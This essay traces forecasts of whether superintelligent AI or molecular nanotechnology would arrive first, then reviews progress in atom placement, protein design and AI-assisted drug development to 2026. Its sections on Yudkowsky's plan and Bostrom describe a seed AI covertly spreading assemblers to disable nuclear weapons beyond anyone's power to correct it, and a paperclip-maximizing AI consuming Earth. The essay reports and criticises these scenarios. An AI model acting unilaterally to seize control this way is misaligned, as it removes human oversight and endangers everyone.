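Yudkowsky admitted that this was implausible if taken literally, since bacteria in a dish also keep doubling but never outweigh the world. The calculation also assumes that faster thinking speeds up every step in making a better computer, including building chip factories. If 15 of the 18 months are instead spent thinking, and three on building and testing that cannot be sped up, the first three doublings take 18, 10.5 and 6.75 months, and no later doubling takes less than three. Computers are then eight times as powerful after three years and about a billion times as powerful after ten. Progress is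 still extremely fast, but people have time to notice it.

The letter predicted that nanotechnology would never become the familiar part of human life that it is in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, because by then "the era of merely human intelligences would be long gone." It did not say that AI would build the nanotechnology.

### A plan to overtake nanotechnology

Three years later, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the order. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its existing pace without help from the others. He put AI at 2020 and nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to wars that might kill everyone, so he wanted to finish an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought this was possible because AI was easier to invest in and speed up than most other technologies.

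His project would start with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Volunteers would help write it, and businesses would adopt early versions because they made software cheaper to develop. Once the AI surpassed people, it would take over the project.

Yudkowsky suggested keeping a small laboratory in the basement for the superintelligence, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that it could use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. The assemblers would spread quietly and copy themselves until, probably a few hours later, there were enough of them to disable the world's nuclear weapons. The world's 150,000 daily deaths would then come to "a screeching halt".

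In this scenario, the AI does the thinking, but the assemblers do nearly all the physical work. Without them, even the most intelligent mind in the world would have only a basement laboratory with which to help a great many dying people.

The schedule is a guess, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be "totally off base". Laboratories often need days to make a new protein and check what it does, so two days would leave no room for a failed attempt. Ending all deaths within hours of that would be harder still, because the machines would have to treat heart disease, infections, cancer and old age in billions of different bodies, with no time to test the treatments on anyone first.

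Yudkowsky was wary of the benefits a lesser AI might bring. He thought AI programs able to write all the world's software could cause mass unemployment by raising productivity too quickly. He therefore wanted to encourage uses that would help people adjust, such as education, and avoid speeding up disruptive ones before the Singularity.

### If nanotechnology came first

Section 3.5.3 of the plan covers what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI. The first priority was to get some people into survival stations in space. Yudkowsky also proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

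His evidence was the chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By his figures, Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov only two, so one might call the machine a billionth as smart, but it still won. Enough computing power might likewise make up for a crude AI program. Nanocomputers would probably be among the first products of nanotechnology, so AI could follow almost immediately.

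Each technology could quickly lead to the other. The best reason for calling intelligence the deeper cause is that a superintelligence could design an assembler by itself, whereas nanocomputers would be useful only if somebody had already written a program able to improve itself. Yudkowsky also left open whether brute force could ever reach human intelligence.

His last resort was to attach tiny devices to a person's brain cells, in the hope of making someone clever enough to write the AI. The devices would have to work inside a living body, and he thought such machines were much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so he expected the weapons to arrive first. If he was right, people who developed nanotechnology without AI would have to survive wars fought with it before they could benefit from its medical uses.

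The danger would also depend on how advanced the first nanotechnology was. On the Extropians list, Brown had suggested that nanotechnology would be most dangerous if automated engineering arrived well before it. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), Yudkowsky argued that this order would be safer. If the design software was ready, the first group to get nanotechnology would have an extremely powerful version at once. It could take over the world "without much fuss", leaving it in charge of everything the machines could make. If the two developed together, rivals would fight with "half-baked weapons". He thought nanotechnology would probably start out primitive.

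### What Bostrom's paper claims

Bostrom made the argument more carefully in 2003, though he called his paper a "cartoonish sketch". He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better at research than any person, and possibly better than all people together, so it would soon develop every technology people could foresee and others they had not thought of.

His main example of a foreseeable technology is mature molecular manufacturing, for which he lists eight applications. They include very powerful computers, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, self-reproducing space probes, "elimination of aging and disease", and uploading (scanning a person's brain and running it as software). He cites *Engines of Creation* for these applications. His list is therefore largely the old case for nanotechnology, with a superintelligence added to make it arrive sooner.

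The list omits poverty, but Bostrom later includes it, along with environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, among the things a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate.

In both passages, AI leads to the benefits and nanotechnology produces them, but neither says that nanotechnology is necessary. Just before the second passage, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could solve almost any problem, or "at least help us" with it, without mentioning nanotechnology. This claim is too weak to settle whether nanotechnology is necessary, because an AI that only made existing drug research a little faster would also be helping.

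He describes two ways a superintelligence could give people an indefinite lifespan, and both depend on molecular manufacturing. One is nanomedicine, for which he cites Freitas. The other is offering to upload people, which seems like an alternative because someone who lives as software has no cells to repair, but he also lists uploading among the things that molecular manufacturing would make possible.

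Bostrom expects a superintelligence to bring rapid progress in every scientific field. His argument therefore allows that it could stop ageing with drugs or gene therapies from ordinary laboratories, though he does not consider this possibility. If molecular manufacturing were physically impossible, the superintelligence would still be the best medical researcher in the world, and Bostrom gives no reason to think it would fail to stop ageing.

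He doesn't treat superintelligence as necessary either. He considers what would happen "if we get nanotechnology first", which assumes that people could build it themselves.

### Kurzweil's three revolutions

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divided the work among three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly meant AI that matches and then exceeds human intelligence.

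He expected longer lives to come mostly from genetics. He thought biotechnology would achieve most of the reversal of ageing by switching off harmful genes, replacing faulty ones and regrowing tissue. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, would reverse whatever ageing biotechnology had not. On this view, many of the promised cures would be possible without either nanofactories or general AI, which is easy to miss in Bostrom's paper.

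Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to provide most of the material abundance, making solar panels for as little as a penny per square metre and almost everything else for roughly the cost of the raw materials. He thought robotics was the most important of the three revolutions because a sufficiently advanced intelligence could overcome any obstacle.

He agreed that a superhuman AI could solve any remaining design problems in nanotechnology. But he thought nanotechnology would also help produce AI, by supplying better computers and nanobots that could scan a working brain in detail. He expected full molecular manufacturing around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029, so in his forecast people would build the first nanofactories with ordinary design software, before general AI existed.

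Kurzweil also doubted that AI would advance rapidly as soon as it matched an ordinary person. He wrote that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get very far, even if they could think faster and remember more. A hundred scientists and engineers would have a better chance. He therefore allowed more than a decade between human-level AI and the Singularity, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped the AI would pass through the human level almost without stopping.

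### A decade between them

J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Nanofuture* McCluskey had reviewed, did expect AI to come first. Around the end of 2008, he argued in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision* that AI and nanotechnology had both drifted from their original goals towards useful products. A satellite navigation unit would have astonished the AI researchers of the 1960s, but owning one doesn't help anybody build the next AI, just as owning an iPod that can hold the text of ten tons of books doesn't help anybody build a cell repair machine.

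He thought both fields were missing "autogeny", his term for the ability of a system to build or extend itself. He expected AI to achieve it within about ten years and nanotechnology in the ten years after that. He repeated the forecast in about 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, where he attributed it to his "futurist's intuition".

He gave his reasons in another Foresight Institute essay from about this time. He thought a large, well-funded effort might produce a few laboratory nanomachines in ten years, but he was sure nobody would fund one, so 2030 or even 2040 was more realistic. He expected AI to attract more money as it became more useful. Its disadvantage was that nobody knew how to make a mind extend itself, while nanotechnologists at least had some idea of what they were trying to build.

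Hall gave AI a smaller part than Yudkowsky did. In his account, AI shortens the time it takes to turn working laboratory nanomachines into products. His example was Drexler's spacesuit, which would need an immense amount of engineering before anyone could wear it safely. He did not claim that AI would invent the nanomachines, so his version needs only good engineering software, not a superintelligence.

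Hall also thought that other technologies could start a similar feedback loop. One was the desktop fabricator, which he expected to develop step by step into a nanofactory. Another was robots that replaced workers in ordinary factories, especially factories that made more robots. If robots could do this with ordinary tools, as Moravec and Lorrey had hoped, AI could bring considerable abundance before anyone could build things atom by atom.

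### Thinking time and waiting time

All these arguments work only if intelligence shortens experiments as well as design. Kurzweil wrote that when scientists are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, they will make a century of progress in an hour. Like Drexler's claim for technical AI, this holds only for thinking. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, so after that hour the scientists would still have to wait about 23 more to see them divide, which would feel to them like more than 2,600 years.

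They would presumably use the time to find a way to avoid the experiment. Kurzweil quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that evolution has to test every change in the real world, while people can imagine the results and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superintelligence might replace many more experiments with simulations, and choose the remaining experiments so well that few were wasted.

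Simulation should work best where scientists know the rules and can choose what to build. The designer of a nanofactory can use stiff, repetitive parts because their behaviour is easier to predict, but a doctor has to treat the body the patient already has. Simulating that body would require facts nobody has measured yet, some of which can be learned only by watching living people for years.

Testing a cure would also take longer than testing a molecular tool. At the speed Drexler calculated, a working tool could repeat an operation a million times a second, so researchers could quickly measure how often it failed. In the melanoma vaccine trial, the two groups of patients looked the same for six months. A superintelligence might therefore build a nanofactory quite quickly but still need years to develop a reliable cure with it. Bostrom lists powerful computers and the end of disease as applications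 of the same technology, but the computers could be ready long before the cures.

### What the AI would want

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty, but whether it did so would depend on its goals. He imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would completely solve the problem of manufacturing without making anyone better off, because it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

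He worried that the builders might keep the benefits for themselves, and that the AI might create a world that looked attractive in advance but had lost something essential to a good human life. To avoid this, he wanted the AI's main goal to be philanthropic, with a significant share of the benefits going to every human being and probably to many other creatures. He thought an AI with such a goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved.

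A nanofactory has no goals, so its owners and their governments decide who benefits, as Carrico stressed. Yudkowsky's plan would take that decision away from them. The AI's assemblers would disable weapons and stop riots before anyone could interfere, so no company could restrict the cures to its customers. For the same reason, nobody could correct the AI if its programmers had made a mistake.

The order of arrival affects who benefits, because anyone who dies before the cures arrive can't be helped by them. Bostrom argued that if superintelligence came first, it might prevent a war fought with nanotechnology, while if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies in turn. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But care takes time, and Yudkowsky was so worried about war that he wrote, "I don't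 think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity people got. A rushed AI might prevent the war and then use its assemblers for something that benefits nobody.

Hall also hoped that AI could make nanotechnology safer. In *Nanotech and AI*, he feared a world with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories" and compared humanity to children with loaded guns. He wrote in the Foresight Institute post that AI could be the adult those children need, but only "if we build it right".

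### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | General AI or beyond | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 1996 letter | Singularity in about 2025 | Familiar only after superhuman intelligence |
| Yudkowsky, at the existing pace | 2020 | 2010 or earlier |
| Yudkowsky, if his plan worked | 2010, preferably 2005 | Days or weeks after the AI |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | About 2025 |
| Hall | By about 2019 | By about 2029 |

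The predicted dates for nanotechnology were too early. Nobody had built a nanofactory by December 2026, a year after Kurzweil's date. Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and he later moved his estimate even earlier. That mistake mattered because his reason for hurrying was the war he expected after nanotechnology arrived.

His hopes for AI by 2005 or 2010 were also far too early, and 2025 passed without a Singularity. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has held up much better. The publisher of one of his later books still advertises the prediction, and after the progress of the past few years it no longer seems extravagant. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought people might have nanobots and superintelligent AI in a century, but considered this less likely than enthusiasts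 did. So far Aaronson's caution looks more justified about nanobots than about AI.

Hall's forecast for AI came closest to what happened. Researchers developed many of the methods behind today's general-purpose systems in the 2010s, and by late 2026 those systems were doing a growing share of the work on their successors, though people still directed much of it. Hall was also right that AI would pull ahead of nanotechnology. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it remains untested whether one could then build the nanotechnology in days, or at all.

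## What became of molecular manufacturing, 2003–2026

By December 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory, and people disagreed about why. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the idea could never work. If he was right, attempts to build by placing atoms should have failed. Drexler blamed a lack of organised effort. Fabulich had argued in 2000 that nanotechnology would have to wait for AI, in which case progress should have been slow until AI could help.

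### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and Finney copied the main passages to the Extropians list. Smalley imagined an assembler picking up a single atom and adding it to a structure. How an atom bonds depends on all the atoms around it, so he argued that the assembler would need a separate arm to control each of those too. The arms are also made of atoms, and they would not all fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the arm carrying it and fail to come off in the right place.

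Drexler answered in an open letter, which opens the exchange in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He wrote that assemblers would not need a finger for each atom, because a tool would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot and the molecule's own bonds would hold its atoms together. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without fingers. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could try a different molecule, position or target.

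Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. Living things use them to make wood and bone, but not silicon crystals or steel. An assembler that relied on enzymes would have the same limits, and one that worked without water would need chemistry nobody knew.

Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together only at the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Other chemical groups, fixed next to the reactive ones, could do some of what water does in a cell. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

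The physicist Philip Moriarty, a sceptic about molecular manufacturing, told an interviewer that Smalley had misunderstood how the proposed reactions would work. Smalley's point about the short list is harder to dismiss, because a factory that made only diamond might need just a few reliable reactions, but one that made most consumer goods would need many more.

### Two reviews and very little money

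Drexler ended his side of the exchange by asking for an independent scientific review. Two days after the letters appeared, a new US law required one, but only of self-assembly, in which random motion brings parts into place. The review committee chose to consider manufacturing as well and reported in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

The committee thought self-assembly could make fairly complex materials and devices but would fail for very complex ones, because errors build up. If each step goes wrong with probability p and nothing corrects the mistakes, then

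chance of a perfect product after n steps = (1 − p)^n.

With one error per thousand steps, a product that takes 100 steps comes out right about 90% of the time, but one that takes 10,000 steps does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Manufacturers deal with such errors by restricting how parts can move and by removing faulty ones, and Drexler's design relies on both.

To make large objects, Drexler's machines would also need to be very fast and waste almost no energy. The committee thought nobody could yet predict their speed or efficiency, partly because building them would require tools that "do not yet exist". It did give one exception to Smalley's rule about water, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which works outside a watery environment.

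The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within about half a century, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison could favour either side. The committee recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. Drexler later said that this advice was missing from the report's executive summary and got little attention.

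In 2015 GiveWell reviewed the field for its Open Philanthropy project, now a separate organisation called Coefficient Giving. It found no focused effort anywhere to develop molecular manufacturing. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion that year but spent it on other goals. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas had designed the respirocyte, took in $2,194 in 2013.

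Some politicians had expected something different. The magazine The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's vision in mind and thought they were investing in it.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, told GiveWell that about $150 million over ten years would make the field significantly larger. That is $15 million a year, or 1% of what the government programme received. Drexler thought it would be hard to rule out success within ten years if a project were well funded and well run.

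Jones, however, thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was difficult. He gave the example of Don Eigler, whose work on moving atoms at IBM had attracted investment. When the hoped-for advances didn't come, the investment stopped. Lack of money and lack of results can each cause the other, so they are hard to separate.

### Placing atoms one at a time

The main tool for moving single atoms is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that a small electric current crosses the gap. The current changes with distance, so the microscope can map the surface atom by atom. The tip can also drag an atom sideways or knock one loose.

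| When | What researchers moved | Surface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | Xenon atoms | Nickel | Patterns that last only at very low temperatures |
| 1990s | Single hydrogen atoms, removed | Silicon | Patterns that survive at room temperature |
| 2000 | Pieces of small molecules, joined together | Copper | Every step of one simple reaction |
| By 2004 | Single phosphorus atoms, added | Silicon | Atoms at chosen sites in a crystal |
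| 2026 | Pairs of carbon atoms, added | Silicon covered with hydrogen | 18 atoms in the shape of an X |

Diamond, the material that nanofactory designers prefer, proved much harder to work with. Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began trying in 2008. After ten months they had only a few blurred images of the surface, and they switched to silicon.

An ordinary microscope tip makes a poor tool because researchers seldom know exactly which atoms are at its end. They often prepare it by touching it to a surface, which rearranges those atoms at random. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. Their probe is a flat silicon chip, and they scatter tall, rigid molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule can be used to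 image the chip and then react with it. The structure grows on the chip, which moves to a fresh molecule after each reaction.

The team works at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its members include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has designed nanofactories. They first used the method to remove hydrogen atoms. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, described how they used it to add carbon:

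1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip with electrical pulses, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They choose a tool molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom, and remove the iodine with a higher voltage.
3. They turn off the voltage and bring the chip and the molecule together repeatedly, each time 50 trillionths of a metre closer, and take an image after each approach.
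4. Once the carbon has bonded to the silicon, pulling the chip away breaks the carbon's bond to the tool, and the pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also added a second pair of carbon atoms to the first, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported on this surface before. The hardest step they tested, completing two such chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

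These results count against the strongest form of Smalley's argument. The tool has to release the carbon to the chip, and the team calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool and the chip differ in strength by only about 1%. Smalley's worry about "sticky fingers" was therefore reasonable, but the tool nearly always released the carbon. The team also didn't need to hold the surrounding atoms in place. In 351 operations, the tool pulled off a hydrogen atom by mistake nine times and a silicon atom probably once.

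His short list has held up better. Barrera and colleagues note that researchers had placed only a few elements and starting molecules with atomic precision. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reports tools that add carbon to silicon or remove silicon atoms. These tools lengthen the list, but it is still far too short for making shoes or laptops.

The method is also far too slow for manufacturing. Cowie and colleagues don't say how long each placement takes, but each one requires several approaches, with an image after every approach. Even at one pair of atoms a second, placing as many atoms as a single respirocyte contains would take about 285 years, compared with a few hours at Drexler's calculated speed.

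Errors are an equally serious problem. At a 93% success rate, the chance of placing 100 pairs without a mistake is about one in 900. The proposed million-atom assembler would need 500,000 pairs if it were made entirely of carbon. To have an even chance of building one perfectly, the team would have to reduce failures from about one in 15 to one in 720,000, or find a way to repair mistakes. The images show when something has gone wrong, and tools that remove atoms might help with repairs.

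The 18-atom X also has no moving parts. The microscope can't make any part of another microscope, so these experiments have not begun to show that such machines could copy themselves. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) described the technology as still in its early stages and largely confined to specialised fields. Moriarty guessed in 2014 that building small three-dimensional particles atom by atom might be possible in about 30 years, and that guess still looks reasonable.

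The carbon experiments take place at four degrees above absolute zero. Jones warned in 2008 that if rigid nanomachines worked only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". This may be too pessimistic about factories, which could keep a vacuum inside and send out finished goods. The objection is more serious for medical nanorobots, which would have to work in warm, wet blood.

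### Building with proteins and DNA

Drexler had proposed a different starting point in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. Cells already contain molecular machines made of protein, so engineers could learn to design new proteins, use them to build simple tools, and use those tools to build better ones. He still preferred this route when he spoke to GiveWell.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are about 10^130 possible chains 100 amino acids long, and most of them don't fold into anything useful. For decades scientists could seldom predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and finding a sequence that would fold into a chosen shape was even harder.

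AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape from its amino acid sequence in 2020. It learned from sequences and shapes that laboratories had already measured. Researchers then used similar methods to design proteins. A program such as RFdiffusion starts with a random scatter of positions and gradually turns it into a plausible protein backbone. A second program proposes amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor checks the result. The laboratory then has to make and test only the most promising candidates.

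DNA is much easier to design with than proteins, because its four letters pair according to simple rules. In DNA origami, a long strand folds into a chosen shape when short strands stick to particular places along it. Researchers were doing this by 2006, without anything like AlphaFold. But DNA is less stiff than diamond and can't do nearly as many kinds of chemistry as proteins.

Drexler described to GiveWell how such materials might lead to a factory. Molecules floating in a liquid would assemble themselves into a tiny 3D printer, with motors that moved its working end about a nanometre at a time in response to light. The printer would uncover selected spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. Later machines could gradually take over moving the blocks into place, until they no longer needed the liquid.

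The printer would be about ten times less precise than the tools in *Nanosystems*, because heat would make its soft parts wobble. Jones liked biological materials as a starting point but couldn't see how to get from soft machines in water to stiff, dry ones. He knew of no technical reason it was impossible, though.

### Drexler puts AI first

In a newsletter article of 31 March 2024, later revised as *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler wrote that after 40 years of disappointing progress, AlphaFold and new design programs had removed the long-standing obstacle on the protein route. He still thought designed proteins were a long way from a factory, with several new kinds of material and machine to develop in between. He expected design to be the slowest part of that work too, and its pace to depend on AI.

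He was right about the first obstacle, since researchers can now design many proteins they could not design before. It is less clear that design will always be the bottleneck. AlphaFold does not solve the problem Jones raised, getting from soft machines to stiff ones, and solving it may depend as much on slow experiments as on design.

Drexler also said readers could set nanotechnology aside for most purposes, because its prospects were "less important than they might seem". He still expected it to cut the cost of spaceflight at least tenfold and to allow doctors to treat disease inside individual cells. But he thought AI would have broadly similar effects on what people could achieve, by improving robots, factories and research. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he wrote. This was a large change of emphasis from 1986, when he had described assemblers as the main source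 of wealth and AI as playing a supporting role in design.

### Proteins that bind

By 2026 a general-purpose AI could do some of this design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reports that the company's models, which were not built specifically for biology, designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. For the first laboratory test, the models designed small proteins meant to stick to one of five target proteins.

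For one target, the model first proposed ways in which the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised programs supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so GPT-6.2 did not do the whole job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the results:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
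|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

At least one of the new small proteins bound each target. The first paper on RFdiffusion reported a 19% success rate on a similar task, but the comparison is rough because the two teams ran separate experiments. The rates in the second and third rows are much higher, probably because those designs started from antibodies that already worked.

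A protein that binds can be useful as a medicine, but binding is only a small part of manufacturing. A manufacturing tool has to pick up a reactive molecule, hold it at the right angle, carry it to a chosen place, bond it there, let go and return for another. OpenAI's test showed only that the proteins could bind. A protein that binds very tightly might be a bad tool because it would not let go, which is Smalley's sticky fingers problem.

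Binding does matter for building the tools themselves, because parts that assemble in a liquid must stick to the right neighbours and not to other parts. Better design software should make such parts easier to produce, but someone would still have to combine them into a machine that moves on command and then use it to make something. Designing one protein that fits another is also much easier than designing hundreds of parts that work together.

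### Whether it had to wait for AI

General-purpose AI arrived before molecular manufacturing, as Hall had predicted. But that doesn't show that molecular manufacturing needed AI, because a difference in funding could also explain the order. Hall had given funding as one reason for his forecast.

Protein design is the best evidence that AI was needed. Scientists had worked on it for decades, and progress sped up greatly once they had the right software. But AlphaFold and RFdiffusion are specialised programs, closer to Drexler's "technical AI" than to a machine that can do most intellectual work, and researchers would have had them even if general AI had never appeared. The history supports Hall's claim that nanotechnology needed good engineering software much better than it supports Yudkowsky's hope that a superintelligence would invent it in a basement.

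DNA origami suggests that design was not the only obstacle. Researchers have been able to design DNA shapes for about 20 years, but nobody has turned them into a factory. In the carbon experiments, too, progress came from new tool molecules, a different arrangement of the microscope and custom hardware. Cowie and colleagues used computer simulations to work out how the atoms were reacting, but they do not credit AI with solving the problem.

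Those experiments also offer some support for Drexler's complaint about funding. A company with government money and a team that put 47 names on one paper has done what Freitas and Merkle could only calculate in the 2000s. The result was still only 18 atoms in an X, which suggests Jones was also right about the difficulty. More money would probably have brought these experiments forward by some years, but it is much less clear that it would have produced a nanofactory by now.

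In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, one nanotechnology researcher guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 even without AI powerful enough to transform society. On that view, AI is not strictly necessary, but developing the technology without it would probably take a long time. The best test of whether people could do so would have been a large, well-run project started in the 1990s, using only the software of the time. Nobody funded one, and a project started now would use AI from the start.

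## Curing disease with AI and ordinary laboratories, 2024–2026

In 1986 Drexler expected cell repair machines to end disease and ageing, with AI helping to program them. But if AI can find cures that ordinary laboratories and drug plants can make, patients may not need the machines. Dario Amodei made the fullest case for this in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He predicted most of the cures that the nanotechnologists had promised, but did not mention nanorobots or molecular manufacturing.

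### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He means an AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. He argues that it would speed up biology about tenfold:

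1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene editor CRISPR.
2. Cleverer researchers could make these discoveries sooner. The same people often make several, and biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes in general.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so copies of the AI could pursue them at the same time.
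4. The AI could therefore fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. CRISPR stands out now because it proved useful, but in 1990 it was one of a great many unexplained oddities in bacteria. Millions of AI researchers could think about all of them, but someone would still have to test the promising ones in a laboratory.

Amodei takes such delays more seriously than Drexler or Kurzweil did. He says intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and is limited by slow experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times to learn what they can't deduce.

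Amodei's forecasts for particular conditions also allow for exceptions:

| Condition | What he expected | What he thought might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer | Perhaps 95% fewer cases and deaths | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by screening embryos, and cures by gene editing | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
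| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Damage in people who already have it |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions that arise from the brain's structure |
| Ageing | Lifespans of about 150 years | Proof, which would take longer than ten years |

In a footnote he lists some of the discoveries he has in mind, including more selective gene editors, better control of the immune system, smaller implants, and stem cells that regrow tissue. He also expects better cell therapies, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a disease, and put them back.

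Nearly all of these use machinery that living cells already have. Drexler wanted machines that could copy themselves because treating a whole body takes trillions of them. A reprogrammed immune cell also copies itself, and making one doesn't require a nanofactory.

Kurzweil also shifted his emphasis from nanobots to AI. In 2005 he expected nanobots to reverse whatever ageing biotechnology could not. His 2024 article for *The Economist* gave the credit to AI that simulates cells, organs and eventually whole bodies. It didn't mention nanobots, though he may only have been short of space. He predicted that between 2029 and 2035, people with healthy habits and access to new therapies would stop becoming more likely to die as they aged.

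Amodei's essay also reached some of the people who had argued about nanotechnology in 2000. *Machines Of Loving Grace by Dario Amodei* (Clark, 2024) is a condensed version sent to an email list. Clark is apparently the same John Clark who had argued that assemblers would not need clever robots. He kept the list of diseases but cut the passage on clinical trials, where the forecast is most open to doubt.

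### From an idea to a patient

Two years later Amodei's company was developing drugs itself. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. 龙 gives the details in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！*, a report on a Chinese news site.

One of the muscular dystrophy treatments came from Mithril Medicine, a company Anthropic bought. Its only employee, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. The treatment went from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months, and the first results were positive. Nobody developed the same treatment without AI for comparison, so it is hard to say how much time Claude saved. Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials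 at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

A treatment like this has to pass through six steps, and AI can help with all of them:

| Step | What AI can shorten | What better manufacturing could shorten | What neither can shorten much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | Reading and comparing the evidence | Building better measuring instruments | Collecting data on diseases that develop slowly |
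| Designing the treatment | Proposing and ranking designs | Making samples to test | Finding out which designs work in living cells |
| Testing in cells and animals | Planning, analysis and some failed attempts | Supplying test material | Waiting for cells and animals to grow and respond |
| Preparing to make it for people | Checking records and drafting documents | Making small, pure, identical batches | Storing a batch to see how long it keeps |
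| Human trials | Choosing doses and patients, and writing reports | Supplying doses | Waiting to see who recovers, relapses or has side effects |
| Approval and delivery | Preparing the application | Making cheap one-patient batches | Deciding who pays |

Anthropic's partners have measured savings at several of these steps. Divergence Labs is developing a food allergy drug that would remove IgE, the antibody behind many allergic reactions, from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, with little human help. In early tests, 20 designs removed IgE from the cells, and three did so better than the standard drug.

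At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing records. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven they had missed. Reviewers then needed less than three hours instead of more than 25. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that usually takes about three months.

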